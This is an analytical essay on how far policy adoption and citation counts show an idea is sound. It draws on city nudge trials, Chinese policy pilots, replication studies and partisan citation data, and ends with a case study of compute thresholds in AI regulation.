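Conditions for adoption were about as good as they get. The changes were cheap, and the evidence came from the city's own residents. City staff had helped design the trials, and lawyers and politicians had already had a chance to object. The team presented the results to city leaders. Of the staff who said years later that they remembered the result, 14 out of 15 recalled it correctly.

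The cities adopted 20 of the 73 nudges, or 27%. DellaVigna and colleagues also asked 118 people, mostly researchers, nudge-unit staff and government workers, to predict what the cities had done:

| Result of the trial | Trials | Adopted | Adoption rate | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 16 | 4 | 25% | 11% |
| Positive, but not statistically significant | 24 | 6 | 25% | 23% |
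| Positive and statistically significant | 33 | 10 | 30% | 47% |

A statistically significant effect is one that chance alone would rarely produce. The forecasters expected cities to be four times as likely to adopt a nudge with a significant effect as a nudge with no effect or a negative one, but cities adopted both kinds at almost the same rate.

Effect size seemed to matter more. Cities adopted 17% of the nudges in the bottom third, 28% in the middle third and 38% in the top third. The forecasters expected 13% in the bottom third and 49% in the top. But with only about 24 trials in each third, the difference between 17% and 38% was not statistically significant.

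### What the likelihood ratios are worth

With these figures, the calculation can use measured adoption rates, whereas the one for AI policy had to use invented rates. Cities adopted 30% of the nudges that had a significant positive effect and 25% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Someone who was 50% confident that a nudge had tested well should become about 55% confident on learning that the city adopted it. Half of the 20 adopted nudges had no significant effect.

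Comparing the top third with the bottom third gives a larger ratio, 38 ÷ 17, or about 2.2. If an observer knows that a nudge was in one of those two groups and thinks either equally likely, learning that it was adopted should make them 69% confident that it was in the top third. But this comparison leaves out the middle third. The percentages imply that 9 of the 20 adopted nudges came from the top third, 7 from the middle and 4 from the bottom, so an adopted nudge was slightly more likely to come from outside the top third than from within it.

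Both ratios rest on few adoptions. If the cities had adopted three more of the nudges with significant effects, the first ratio would be 1.6 instead of 1.2. Treating the trials as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 for the first ratio and from 0.8 to 6.3 for the second. At the low end of either range, adoption would slightly reduce confidence in a nudge, while at the high end of the second it would raise 50% confidence to 86%. The data rule out the possibility that the cities were very discerning on the first measure, but they leave almost every possibility open on the second.

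The trials were also noisy, so their results can be wrong about whether a nudge works, which is what an observer usually wants to know. Suppose a nudge that works has an 80% chance of a significant result and a useless one has a 5% chance, and cities adopt 30% of nudges with a significant result and 25% of the rest. They will then adopt 29% of the nudges that work and just over 25% of the useless ones, so the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.15. If only half of the nudges that work get a significant result, it falls to 1.09. The ratio of 2.2 has the same problem, because some nudges reached the top third by luck. This is especially likely because the researchers ranked each trial by its most effective version, and the best of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate. The ratio for whether a nudge works could be higher than these figures only if city staff knew something that the trial had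 missed, such as complaints from residents.

Noise is also a weak excuse for the cities, because most of the results were fairly precise. The standard error in the median trial was about 0.6 percentage points. DellaVigna and colleagues fitted a model in which officials combine the trial result with their prior expectations, and found that cities behaved as if they gave the median trial a weight of only 13%. At that weight, an official who expected an improvement of 0.4 points and saw one of 5 points would raise her estimate to just 1 point. That would be stubborn, given that two trials found effects above 20 points. But the cities may not have doubted the results, since a city that believed a result but never got round to using it would look the same in the data.

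### Old letters and new letters

The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had sent the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted the nudge in 67% of trials that changed an existing communication (14 of 21), but in only 12% of trials where they had sent nothing of the kind before (6 of 52). The forecasters had expected 41% and 30%. Government workers' forecasts were closer than the rest, but they still predicted less than half of the actual gap.

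No other feature predicted adoption nearly as well as whether the communication already existed. Larger cities adopted 32% of nudges and smaller ones 22%. Cities that still employed someone who had worked on the trial adopted 33%, and the others 19%. Neither difference was statistically significant. For a randomly chosen pair of one adopted and one rejected nudge, ranking by the strength of the evidence puts the adopted one higher 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Ranking by whether the communication already existed does so 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

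DellaVigna and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The first is money, since an existing letter already has a budget for paper and postage. But the gap was almost the same for emails and texts, which cost next to nothing to send. The second is that departments that already write to residents are better run. But the gap was just as large between trials within the same city, and the departments in the study posted and updated online forms about as often as similar departments elsewhere. The third is some hidden difference, such as officials having more faith in nudges to existing letters. The researchers think the opposite is more likely, because a city needs more faith in an idea to set up a new mailing for it. Controlling for policy area, staff seniority and other features also made the estimated gap slightly larger.

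That leaves organisational inertia, the explanation they favour. To adopt a nudge, a city has to send a communication and choose its wording. If it already sends a letter, the staff and routine are in place and somebody only has to change the text. If the letter was new for the trial, somebody has to set it up again afterwards or nothing goes out. The records fit this explanation well, because whenever a city failed to adopt a nudge in a new communication, it had stopped sending the communication rather than gone back to worse wording.

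The response to evidence also looks quite different once the two kinds of trial are apart. DellaVigna and colleagues report the adoption rates for existing communications, and subtracting those from the totals gives the rates for new ones:

| | Adopted after a significant positive effect | Adopted after any other result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing communication | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 of 11 (45%) | 2.0 |
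| New communication | 1 of 23 (4%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 0.25 |

For existing letters, learning that a city adopted a nudge raises confidence that it tested well from 50% to 66%. Learning that the city didn't adopt it lowers that confidence to about 15%, a larger change, because cities kept nearly all the nudges that clearly worked. For new letters, adoption lowers confidence that a nudge tested well, though one adoption against five could easily be luck. Even the pattern for existing letters is only suggestive, because with 21 trials, luck would produce a gap at least that extreme about 6% of the time. If the pattern is real, the overall ratio of 1.2 averages cases where officials used the evidence with cases where hardly anyone did.

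City staff gave a similar account. The researchers went back to cities that had found a good effect but not adopted the nudge, and surveyed 45 officials elsewhere. Both groups said it would help most if the people in charge made adoption a priority. They ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders lowest. One official said that if evaluation isn't part of what a manager expects, "it falls off their priority list".

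If the cities had adopted every nudge with a positive effect, they would have improved the outcomes targeted in the trials by an average of 2.70 percentage points. They gained 0.89 points, a third of that. For existing communications they gained 2.31 of a possible 3.24 points, and for new ones 0.32 of a possible 2.48. These figures assume that every effect would have lasted at the size measured in the trial, so both the achieved and the missed gains were probably smaller.

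Counting adopted letters may understate the trials' influence. After 22% of the trials, departments used the ideas in other letters or ran trials of their own. This was more common when the trial had a significant effect, but no more common when the letter existed before the trial. The pattern resembles Weiss's account of research that changes how officials think without settling any one decision. But these findings depend on what staff chose to mention, and the researchers call this part of their work exploratory.

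### Larger programmes, and tests in favourable places

Kremer and colleagues (2019) looked at larger innovations than a letter, studying 41 grants from a US government fund for testing new ideas in poor countries, such as home solar systems and cookstoves. As DellaVigna and colleagues summarise it, 24% of these innovations grew to reach more than a million people. Innovations that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build one, although Kremer and colleagues caution that they may also have been cheaper. Their data can't show whether better innovations spread more, because they estimated benefits and costs for only four, all of which had spread. DellaVigna and colleagues also found signs that existing infrastructure helped in the Brazilian tax-letter experiment, where the information session may have had more effect on cities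 that already sent letters, but another model fits those data about as well.

The profit motive doesn't reliably lead companies to adopt what tests well either, and most AI laboratories are companies. In the studies that DellaVigna and colleagues collect, 14% of Pakistani football makers took up a more efficient production method after seeing evidence for it. Indian textile plants were using 46% of the management practices that consultants had recommended nine years earlier. None of the ten branches of a US car rental firm kept a pricing scheme that the firm had tried out.

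China's central government has tested policies on a much larger scale. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) examine 633 trials since 1980 in which a ministry tried out a policy in a few places before deciding whether to extend it. The policies included carbon trading and insurance against farming disasters, and 54% of the trials led to a national policy, twice the rate in the American cities. But the trials were not randomised, and two things made the results look better than they should have.

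One was the choice of sites. In the working paper, Wang and Yang find that more than 80% of the experiments took place in localities that were more economically developed than a representative sample. The other was the extra resources local politicians put into making an experiment succeed, which nobody could repeat across the whole country. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary, *Policy Experimentation in China*, explains that a policy's effects vary from place to place, so results from unusual places are a poor guide to the average, and unusual effort exaggerates them further. According to Wang and Yang, the central government didn't fully allow for either when it drew up national policy.

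Governments can have good reasons to start in a promising place. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026), which reuses the data on farm insurance, points out that Chinese ministries often set a goal and leave localities to work out the details. A capable local government is more likely to find a version that works, and others can then copy it. Starting there is a sensible way to develop a policy, though the results are a poor guide to what it will do in an average county. This happens outside China too. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) cites work by the economist Hunt Allcott on the tendency to test programmes first where they are most likely to succeed.

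A government can therefore follow its tests closely and still adopt many policies that don't work. Suppose a ministry extends nationally every policy that succeeds in its pilot. In ordinary towns making an ordinary effort, pilots succeed for 80% of the policies that would work nationally and 20% of those that wouldn't, so national adoption has a likelihood ratio of 4. In rich towns with ambitious mayors, pilots succeed for 95% and 60%, and the ratio drops to 1.6. Someone who was 40% confident that a policy would work should become 73% confident if the ministry adopts it after pilots in ordinary towns, but only 51% confident if the pilots were in rich towns with ambitious mayors. The American cities had the opposite problem. Their tests were good, but they mostly didn't act on them.

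The most encouraging case is Volden's finding that US states tended to copy the children's health insurance programmes that worked. It fits the findings on letters better than it first appears to, because the states were changing programmes they already had the staff and budgets to run, and the cities also responded to evidence when changing something they already did. But nobody assigned the policies at random. A programme can succeed because its state is rich or well run, so a state that copies it may not get the same results.

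### Eleven AI measures

Nobody has a list of tested AI policies to set beside these. The closest thing is a small exercise in the appendix of a paper about something else. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, built a collection of AI policies and their outcomes to test how well language models can forecast policy. The appendix describes an earlier version of the system, including a table of eleven real measures. Each has a score for public salience, meaning how much the public worries about the problem, and a rating for what it would cost industry. Grouping the measures by those two features gives:

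| | Low or medium cost to industry | High cost to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Salience of 0.6 or more | 3 of 3 adopted | no cases |
| Salience below 0.6 | 2 of 3 adopted | 1 of 5 adopted |

The three popular, cheap measures were rules on election deepfakes, a ban on AI voices in robocalls and a ban on non-consensual AI imagery. The five costly ones included licences for the most advanced models and a comprehensive federal AI law. Of the five, only transparency duties for general-purpose AI passed, in a jurisdiction listed in the table as a "regulatory union". Le and colleagues conclude that adoption follows public concern rather than what experts consider most important.

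Eleven cases are too few to show that salience affects adoption. If it had no effect, three measures picked at random from the table would all be adopted ones 12% of the time. The table also includes no measure that was both salient and costly, so it can't separate the effect of salience from that of low cost. Cost alone classifies nine of the eleven cases correctly, while the combination of high salience and low cost classifies eight.

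The coding is a bigger worry. Le and colleagues took salience from opinion polls, but the polls they list are about deepfakes, scams, job losses and bias, and none of these explains the score of 0.40 for a licence on advanced models. They say that cost was "coded per measure" but name no independent coder, so they presumably did it themselves, and someone who knows that a bill failed may be more likely to rate it as costly. They count one entry, "voluntary firm commitments (binding)", as not adopted, although they say elsewhere in the same appendix that voluntary commitments pass easily. The table has no ratings of expert opinion or of whether each measure would work. To their credit, Le and colleagues say that they keep most of this earlier material for completeness and don't claim it as a result of the new paper.

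The main part of the paper covers 558 bills about AI in the US Congress since 2015, of which 14 (2.5%) became law. At that rate, a bill's failure is almost no evidence that it is unsound, even if Congress is three times as likely to pass a sound bill as an unsound one.

Le and colleagues also tried to predict which AI measures would pass. They scored each method by averaging its accuracy on measures that passed and its accuracy on measures that failed. A language model given a summary of the measure scored 80%, while a rule based only on jurisdiction scored 86%. Le and colleagues warn that this result partly reflects which cases are in the collection, since passes and failures come disproportionately from different jurisdictions. Still, anyone who wants to show that legislatures respond to the content of AI proposals would first have to predict outcomes more accurately than the jurisdiction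 rule does.

### From letters to treaties

There are two reasons to expect a lower likelihood ratio for AI strategy than for the letters. The city officials knew the measured effect of the exact change they were considering on their own residents, while a minister deciding whether to back a treaty on advanced AI has arguments and forecasts but no trial result. Most of the political obstacles to the letters had also been cleared before the trials began, whereas the obstacles to AI rules come after the analysis and can prevent the rules from being adopted.

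The best counterargument is that the letters didn't matter much to anybody. Most of the failures happened because nobody took up the job, and a government is unlikely to decide on a licensing scheme for AI laboratories that way. Ministers, lawyers, companies and journalists would all read the proposal, and some of them would look for mistakes. This could make the ratio higher than 1.2, depending on which mistakes they can find. A company's lobbyists will spot an underestimate of what the scheme costs, but they have less reason to look for a flaw that would make it too weak, and no trial would reveal that flaw.

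The difference between existing and new letters probably carries over to AI policy. Adding a question about AI to an incident report that hospitals already file is like rewording an existing letter, while an international inspectorate would need new staff, a budget and routines. If governments treat AI proposals as the cities treated nudges, changes to existing procedures will be common among adopted ideas whether or not they are more valuable. A government's refusal to add the question would also be better evidence against that proposal than its failure to create the inspectorate would be against the inspectorate.

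The Chinese experiments suggest that pilot programs in AI policy could also mislead. Suppose a government tries out safety audits with laboratories that volunteer. They are likely to be the ones with the least to hide, and they may assign their best engineers to help the auditors. The audits could go very well in the trial and still fail at a laboratory that took part only because the law required it.

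Regulators could run proper trials of some parts of AI policy. For example, a regulator could send a short incident form to half of the companies it oversees and a long one to the other half, then count the reports that come back. The trial would show which form gets more reports, but not whether the reports make a catastrophe less likely, which is the most important claim in the strategic idea behind the form.

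## Whether the most cited research is the most reliable

Few policies have both a trial result and a record of who adopted them, so people who measure influence across thousands of studies usually count citations. Universities use citation counts to decide whom to promote, and databases now also count citations in government documents.

A citation is much weaker evidence that an idea is sound than an adoption, because it doesn't commit anyone to anything. A ministry that adopts a reporting rule has to write the regulation and defend it, while an official who cites a paper on reporting rules only adds a line to a document. She may cite the paper because it changed her mind, because she wants to dispute it, because it supports a decision she has already made, or because it came up first in a search. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) argues that scientists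 also cite papers mainly to help persuade readers. Even Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, noted that citations reflect a paper's usefulness and not its quality.

Citations could still be good evidence of reliability if useful papers tended to be right. Replication can test this, because repeating a study with new data measures its reliability independently of its popularity.

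### The 2026 replications

The largest recent effort, SCORE, published its main results in April 2026. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the programme. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 164 papers that well-known journals published between 2009 and 2018. About half (49%) succeeded, meaning the new study found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The median effect was less than half as large as in the original studies.

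Tyner and colleagues didn't examine what distinguished the papers that replicated, so their results don't show whether highly cited papers did better or worse. A companion preprint, Abatayo and colleagues' *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2026), compares replication and similar tests with other possible signs that a finding is credible. Most of the correlations were weak, and their absolute values had a median of 0.08 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.55.

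A correlation of 0.08 is close to useless for judging a single paper. Suppose half of all papers replicate, and someone sorts them into a top half and a bottom half by some sign of credibility. With a correlation of 0.08, learning that a paper is in the top half should raise confidence that it will replicate from 50% to 54%. With a correlation of 0.55, confidence would rise to 78%. SCORE does not directly show whether highly cited papers are more reliable, but it is a reason to expect little from any single shortcut.

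Asking people who know the field seems to work better. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), two methods of collecting human forecasts predicted SCORE's replication results with 76% and 78% accuracy, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. If forecasters are right 76% of the time about both good and bad findings, their approval has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 (76 ÷ 24). That ratio may be too high, because the accuracy figures are each method's best score among several ways of scoring, and because Abatayo and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.23 between replication and the human and machine predictions taken together.

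*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026), another large project from the same month, reanalysed the data from 110 recent papers, making different but reasonable choices about the analysis. Of the estimates that had been statistically significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. Prestige may attract citations, but this share was not related to how prestigious or experienced the original authors were compared with the reanalysts. All the papers came from leading journals that require authors to share their data, so the sample probably left out the least reliable research.

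### The citation gap

The best-known evidence that popular findings are less reliable comes from *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021), which examined 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics, and the journals Nature and Science. Half of the papers had failed to replicate. Those papers received about 16 more citations a year than the others, and about 153 more in total by the end of 2019. For comparison, papers in Nature and Science averaged around 40 citations a year, and papers in the psychology journals between 3 and 6.

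Experts seem to have predicted many of the failures. In prediction markets held before the replications, researchers bet against many of the papers that later failed. The papers they doubted had more citations, even after Serra-Garcia and Gneezy controlled for the statistical power of the original studies, so the experts were noticing more than small samples.

If experts could spot these papers, it is odd that expert reviewers accepted them. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. An editor might want to be 70% sure of a dull finding but only 40% sure of a surprising one. The journal's surprising papers would then fail more often and be cited more. This is the selection effect behind Berkson's paradox, and if it explains the gap, the gap may not exist in research as a whole. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say they cannot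 test this explanation, and they had no data on rejected papers.

A lower bar for surprising results can be reasonable, because a surprising finding is worth more if it turns out to be right, and other scientists can check it. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) simulates a field in which researchers are more likely to replicate a finding if it has many citations, and argues that science can work well even when many findings fail to replicate. But a minister who reads about the finding is unlikely to know that the journal gave it only a 40% chance of being right, and may act before anyone has checked it.

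The gap is less certain than its fame suggests. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that it is small and not statistically significant when the psychology project is analyzed on its own. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also finds that citations don't predict replicability in psychology. The estimated gap is largest for Nature and Science, where only eight papers failed to replicate.

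Citations are also spread very unevenly, so a few famous papers can change an average a lot. If 36 of the 40 failed papers had as many citations as the successful ones, and the other four had 160 more a year, the average gap would still be 16 a year. Citation counts would then be no help in judging most of the papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a model suited to uneven counts and got similar results from dozens of variations on it, but they were still estimating an average difference.

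*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) draws on a much larger set of 45,144 articles and reaches the less dramatic conclusion stated in its title. The safest reading of these studies is that a high citation count is not evidence that a finding in these fields is reliable, and is at most weak evidence against it.

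### After a finding fails

A failed replication should greatly reduce people's confidence in a finding. Suppose a finding is 50% likely to be true, and that a replication would succeed 90% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A failure should then lower the probability that the finding is true to about 10%.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in how often other papers cited a study after it failed to replicate. Only 12% of the later citations acknowledged the failure or mentioned conflicting evidence. At that rate, an official who reads five later papers that cite such a study has a 53% chance of finding no mention of either.

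Their data stop at the end of 2019, and the replications of the Nature and Science papers came out only in 2018, so some of the later citing papers were probably finished before then. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 psychology papers for longer and estimated that citations fell by an average of 14% after a published failure, with the drop growing over time. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) studied 98 articles and estimated a drop of 5% to 9%, which was not statistically significant. It also found that fewer than 3% of the papers that cited the originals cited the replication. The two estimates are compatible, since a drop of this size is hard to detect with 98 articles. Both estimated drops are much smaller than the loss of confidence that a failed replication should cause.

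Economists, too, keep citing papers that have been criticised. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer looked at comments that the American Economic Review published between 2010 and 2020 on earlier papers. Other economists hardly cited the comments and went on citing the original papers as often as before, even when a comment had found substantial problems. But in a survey, the critics and the original authors often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood, so some economists who keep citing a criticised paper may have read the criticism and rejected it.

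### Citations in policy documents

Most policy documents cite no research. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined about 17.5 million documents in Overton, a global database of policy documents, as of June 2025. Only 7.7% contained scholarly references, and 10.6% cited other policy documents. These shares varied widely by country, language, topic and type of source, so a researcher's count of policy citations depends partly on where her readers work. Research can also be influential without being cited, because officials rarely cite ideas they take for granted.

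The Journalist's Resource's *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science* summarises work by Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) on congressional committees and ideological think tanks. The share of documents that cited science rose from less than 20% in 1995 to more than 35% in 2020. Committees under Democratic control were 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those under Republican control, and left-leaning think tanks were five times as likely as right-leaning ones. Only 5% to 6% of the cited papers were cited by both sides.

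Both sides could have been citing good research despite the low overlap. Furnas and his colleagues compared two reports on the minimum wage, one from the left-of-centre Urban Institute and one from the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute. Together the reports cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both. The Urban Institute cited several papers on how the gains and losses are distributed, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on jobs and the supply of labour. Even if all 62 papers were reliable, either report could mislead a reader who saw only that one, and counting the good papers it cites would not reveal the problem.

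Most of these documents also come from people who advise decision-makers. The study covered 191,118 think tank publications and 49,345 committee documents, so about four in five came from think tanks. An AI institute could collect a fair number of "policy citations" from other institutes without anyone in government reading its work.

### Papers that both parties cite

When only one party cites a paper, it may do so because the paper suits its views. That explanation is weaker when both parties cite the paper, so papers cited by both might be better. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that both parties had cited 6.70% of papers, compared with the 14.08% expected if partisanship made no difference. Papers cited by both were concentrated in areas such as taxation, markets and healthcare costs, and were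 scarce on the environment, race and gender. In computer science, the field closest to AI, both parties cited the same papers only 20% to 25% as often as expected.

Papers that both parties cited had on average 63 times as many scientific citations as a typical paper in their field, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one party cited. A large difference remained when Furnas and Wang compared papers with nearly identical content. Since scientific standing is measured here by citations, the study shows that both parties cite famous papers, and the replication evidence gives no reason to think that famous papers are more reliable. Shared papers also tended to be older and were less often preprints. This is slightly more encouraging because critics have had more time to find mistakes in them, but citations do not fall when critics find mistakes.

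Some of the difference in fame may come from arithmetic alone. If left-leaning sources made 80% of all policy citations and no source considered a paper's politics or quality, a paper with two policy citations would have one from each side 32% of the time, while a paper with ten would have at least one from each side 89% of the time. Famous papers attract more citations of every kind, so they would end up on the shared list more often even in this case. Comparing papers on the same topic doesn't remove the effect.

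The congressional data also don't reliably show which party cited a paper, because Furnas and Wang assigned each committee document to the party that controlled the chamber, and the minority party can usually invite witnesses to a hearing too. If a Democratic witness cites a paper in 2010, when Democrats control the House, and again in 2012, when Republicans do, the paper counts as cited by both parties. This may partly explain why the overlap in Congress was fairly close to what chance would produce (14.88% against 20.82%), while the overlap between think tanks was less than half of what chance would produce (7.43% against 15.60%).

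Citation by both parties is stronger evidence that a paper is sound when the party that dislikes its conclusion cites it to concede the point rather than to attack it. Suppose one party likes a paper's conclusion and would cite it whether or not it was sound. The other party dislikes the conclusion, and cites 4% of such papers when they are sound, because it has to concede the point, and 1% when they are unsound. Citation by both parties is then four times as likely for a sound paper as for an unsound one, and should raise confidence that the paper is sound from 40% to 73%. If the second party also cites another 3% of the unsound papers to attack them, it cites 4% of both kinds, and confidence should stay at 40%. Furnas and Wang count citations without separating concessions from attacks, and they point out that the two parties may read the same paper differently or use it for different purposes.

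Researchers could directly check the reliability of papers cited by both parties by looking at those SCORE tried to replicate. But at a rate of 6.70%, only about 11 of SCORE's 164 papers would qualify, and probably fewer, since most papers are never cited in policy documents. Even if 8 of those 11 had replicated, a result at least that good would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

### Findings, forecasts and values

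Replication is an imperfect measure of whether a finding is right. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 ways of deciding whether a replication had succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. *Evaluation of replication success* (2026), a reanalysis of the SCORE data, questions whether one replication per study is enough to draw a conclusion. Tyner and colleagues also warn that a successful replication can repeat a mistake in the original. For example, if both studies use the same faulty measure of trust in AI, their results can agree and both be wrong.

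These data also leave out most AI strategy research. SCORE accepted only quantitative papers with a positive, statistically tested result about people or organisations. An essay on whether governments should license AI laboratories has no such result to replicate.

Parts of a strategic idea can still depend on research that someone could replicate. For example, supporters of requiring AI developers to report serious incidents might cite a finding that hospitals which report their errors later make fewer of them. They would also need to forecast that dangerous AI systems will cause small accidents before large ones, since otherwise the reports would come too late to help prevent the large ones. And they would need to judge that the extra safety is worth the burden on developers, which is partly a question of values.

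A replication can test only the hospital finding. Suppose the finding and the forecast are independent, each is 50% likely to be right, and the proposal works only if both are right. The proposal then has a 25% chance of working. If replications raise confidence in the finding to 90%, the chance rises to 45%, but no number of hospital studies could raise it above 50%.

*Evidence Under Scrutiny*, a brief for policymakers by Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2026), advises governments to rely on evidence that someone has independently reproduced, and to avoid expanding a programme based on a single study. It also reports that one in four of the studies examined contained an unnoticed coding error. An AI strategist can follow this advice for the hospital finding by asking whether anyone has repeated the study or rerun its analysis. For the forecast about small accidents, the closest substitute is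 to ask well-informed people who don't already support the proposal how likely they think the forecast is to come true, and why.

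## Four AI strategy ideas: why they spread and how they have held up

A few prominent ideas about advanced AI now have a track record, although nobody has tested such ideas in trials. Governments used training compute to decide which models to regulate. AI laboratories tied their safeguards to tests for dangerous capabilities. A large funder relied on a forecast built from facts about brains and evolution. In 2026 the heads of several laboratories called for slower development. In each case, observers can compare the idea's claims with the adopters' statements, their other possible motives, and the independent evidence that has emerged since.

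These four ideas are included because they became influential, so they can illustrate how ideas spread but can't show how often adopted ideas are sound. Estimating that would require a sample of adopted ideas chosen without knowing how they turned out.

### Regulating models by training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so 10,000 of them would need a year to perform 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler estimate that this much computing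 would cost about $70 million.

Compute thresholds assume that more compute tends to make a model better at predicting its data, that better prediction tends to make it more capable, and that a more capable model tends to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler, who support thresholds, say that none of these links is perfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. If the correlation at each link were 0.8, and each factor affected later ones only through the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5.

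Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins, when the finished model can't yet be tested. The company renting out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. A developer using given methods can't cut compute to escape the rule without making its model worse, and only rich companies can afford to cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute to choose which models to look at, and test what those models can do to decide which safeguards they need. They think the US order and the AI Act mostly work this way. The order required companies to notify the government, protect the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. The AI Act also requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

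In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that thresholds are likely to fail. Small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Better data and training methods can replace compute, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. The US order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. One model had already used six times that much compute without seeming more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Hooker's most damaging point is that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. She would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes each year to cover, for example, the top 5%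 to 10% of models on an index of several measures.

Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks what thresholds are for and misdescribes the rules that use them. Their reply works against the complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger, since a filter doesn't need to measure danger well. It is weaker against the complaint about small models, because later tests can't catch a model that the filter let through. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a threshold picks out 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. If a full set of tests costs $1 million per model, testing the other 970 would cost $970 million and find two more dangerous models, at $485 million each. If small models then improve until the threshold catches only five of the ten, the cost per missed model falls to $194 million. That is still far too much to spend on preventing a nuisance,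 but it may be well worth spending if the model could help someone start a pandemic.

Both sides had a stake in the debate. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer, and one of her examples of an efficient smaller model is Cohere's own. Cohere's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay to suggest alternatives to policymakers. Heim and Koessler worked at an institute that studies AI governance. They found only four papers that had discussed compute as a basis for regulation and suggested thresholds, and Heim had co-written at least two of them. So governments adopted the idea when few people had examined it in print.

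Hooker finds it "very hard to trace" how thresholds caught on so fast. Ease of measurement must be part of the reason, because officials drafting a rule need a line that lawyers can apply. The low initial cost probably helped too. By Hooker's account, no model in use in mid-2024 met the US threshold and only a handful would meet the European one, and a rule that applies to almost nobody at first meets little opposition. Cheap measures also did better in the small GPS-Bench table of AI policies.

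The European decision was not fully independent of the American one. Hooker cites the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who said the order's numbers had huge "signaling power", and she thinks they probably shaped the European debate. But the EU chose a threshold ten times lower. That is some evidence that its negotiators had thought about which models they wanted to cover, but not that 10²⁵ was the right threshold.

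### What happened to the thresholds

Developers soon found that they could also improve their models by letting them use more computing power while answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could break the whole approach, because a model below the threshold could become as powerful as models above it. But it notes that a model of GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times more computing power per answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts. Neither the US order nor the AI Act attached any duty to computing done after training.

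Thresholds can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. If most of them are harmless by then, regulators will spend their time on harmless models while missing some dangerous ones below the threshold. Heim and Koessler anticipated that thresholds would need to be updated and used alongside other measures, but they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

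On this evidence, using compute as a filter was a sound idea in 2023, when the most capable language models were those trained with the most compute. But nobody gave an argument for the particular numbers. Whether the idea is still correct depends on how often governments revise the filter.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. His party had promised to repeal it, saying it held back innovation. The order also covered civil rights, privacy and government hiring, and the compute threshold disappeared with everything else. Trump would presumably have revoked the order whether or not compute was a good filter, so the revocation was no reason to think less of thresholds. It was also a mistake to think much more highly of them because Biden had signed the order.

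California is a more informative case. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and quantity of computing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied the following month that the alternative, testing every new model for dangerous abilities, would ruin many startups. Newsom had meanwhile asked three academics to lead a study. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to be ready to change both the metric and the cutoff. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

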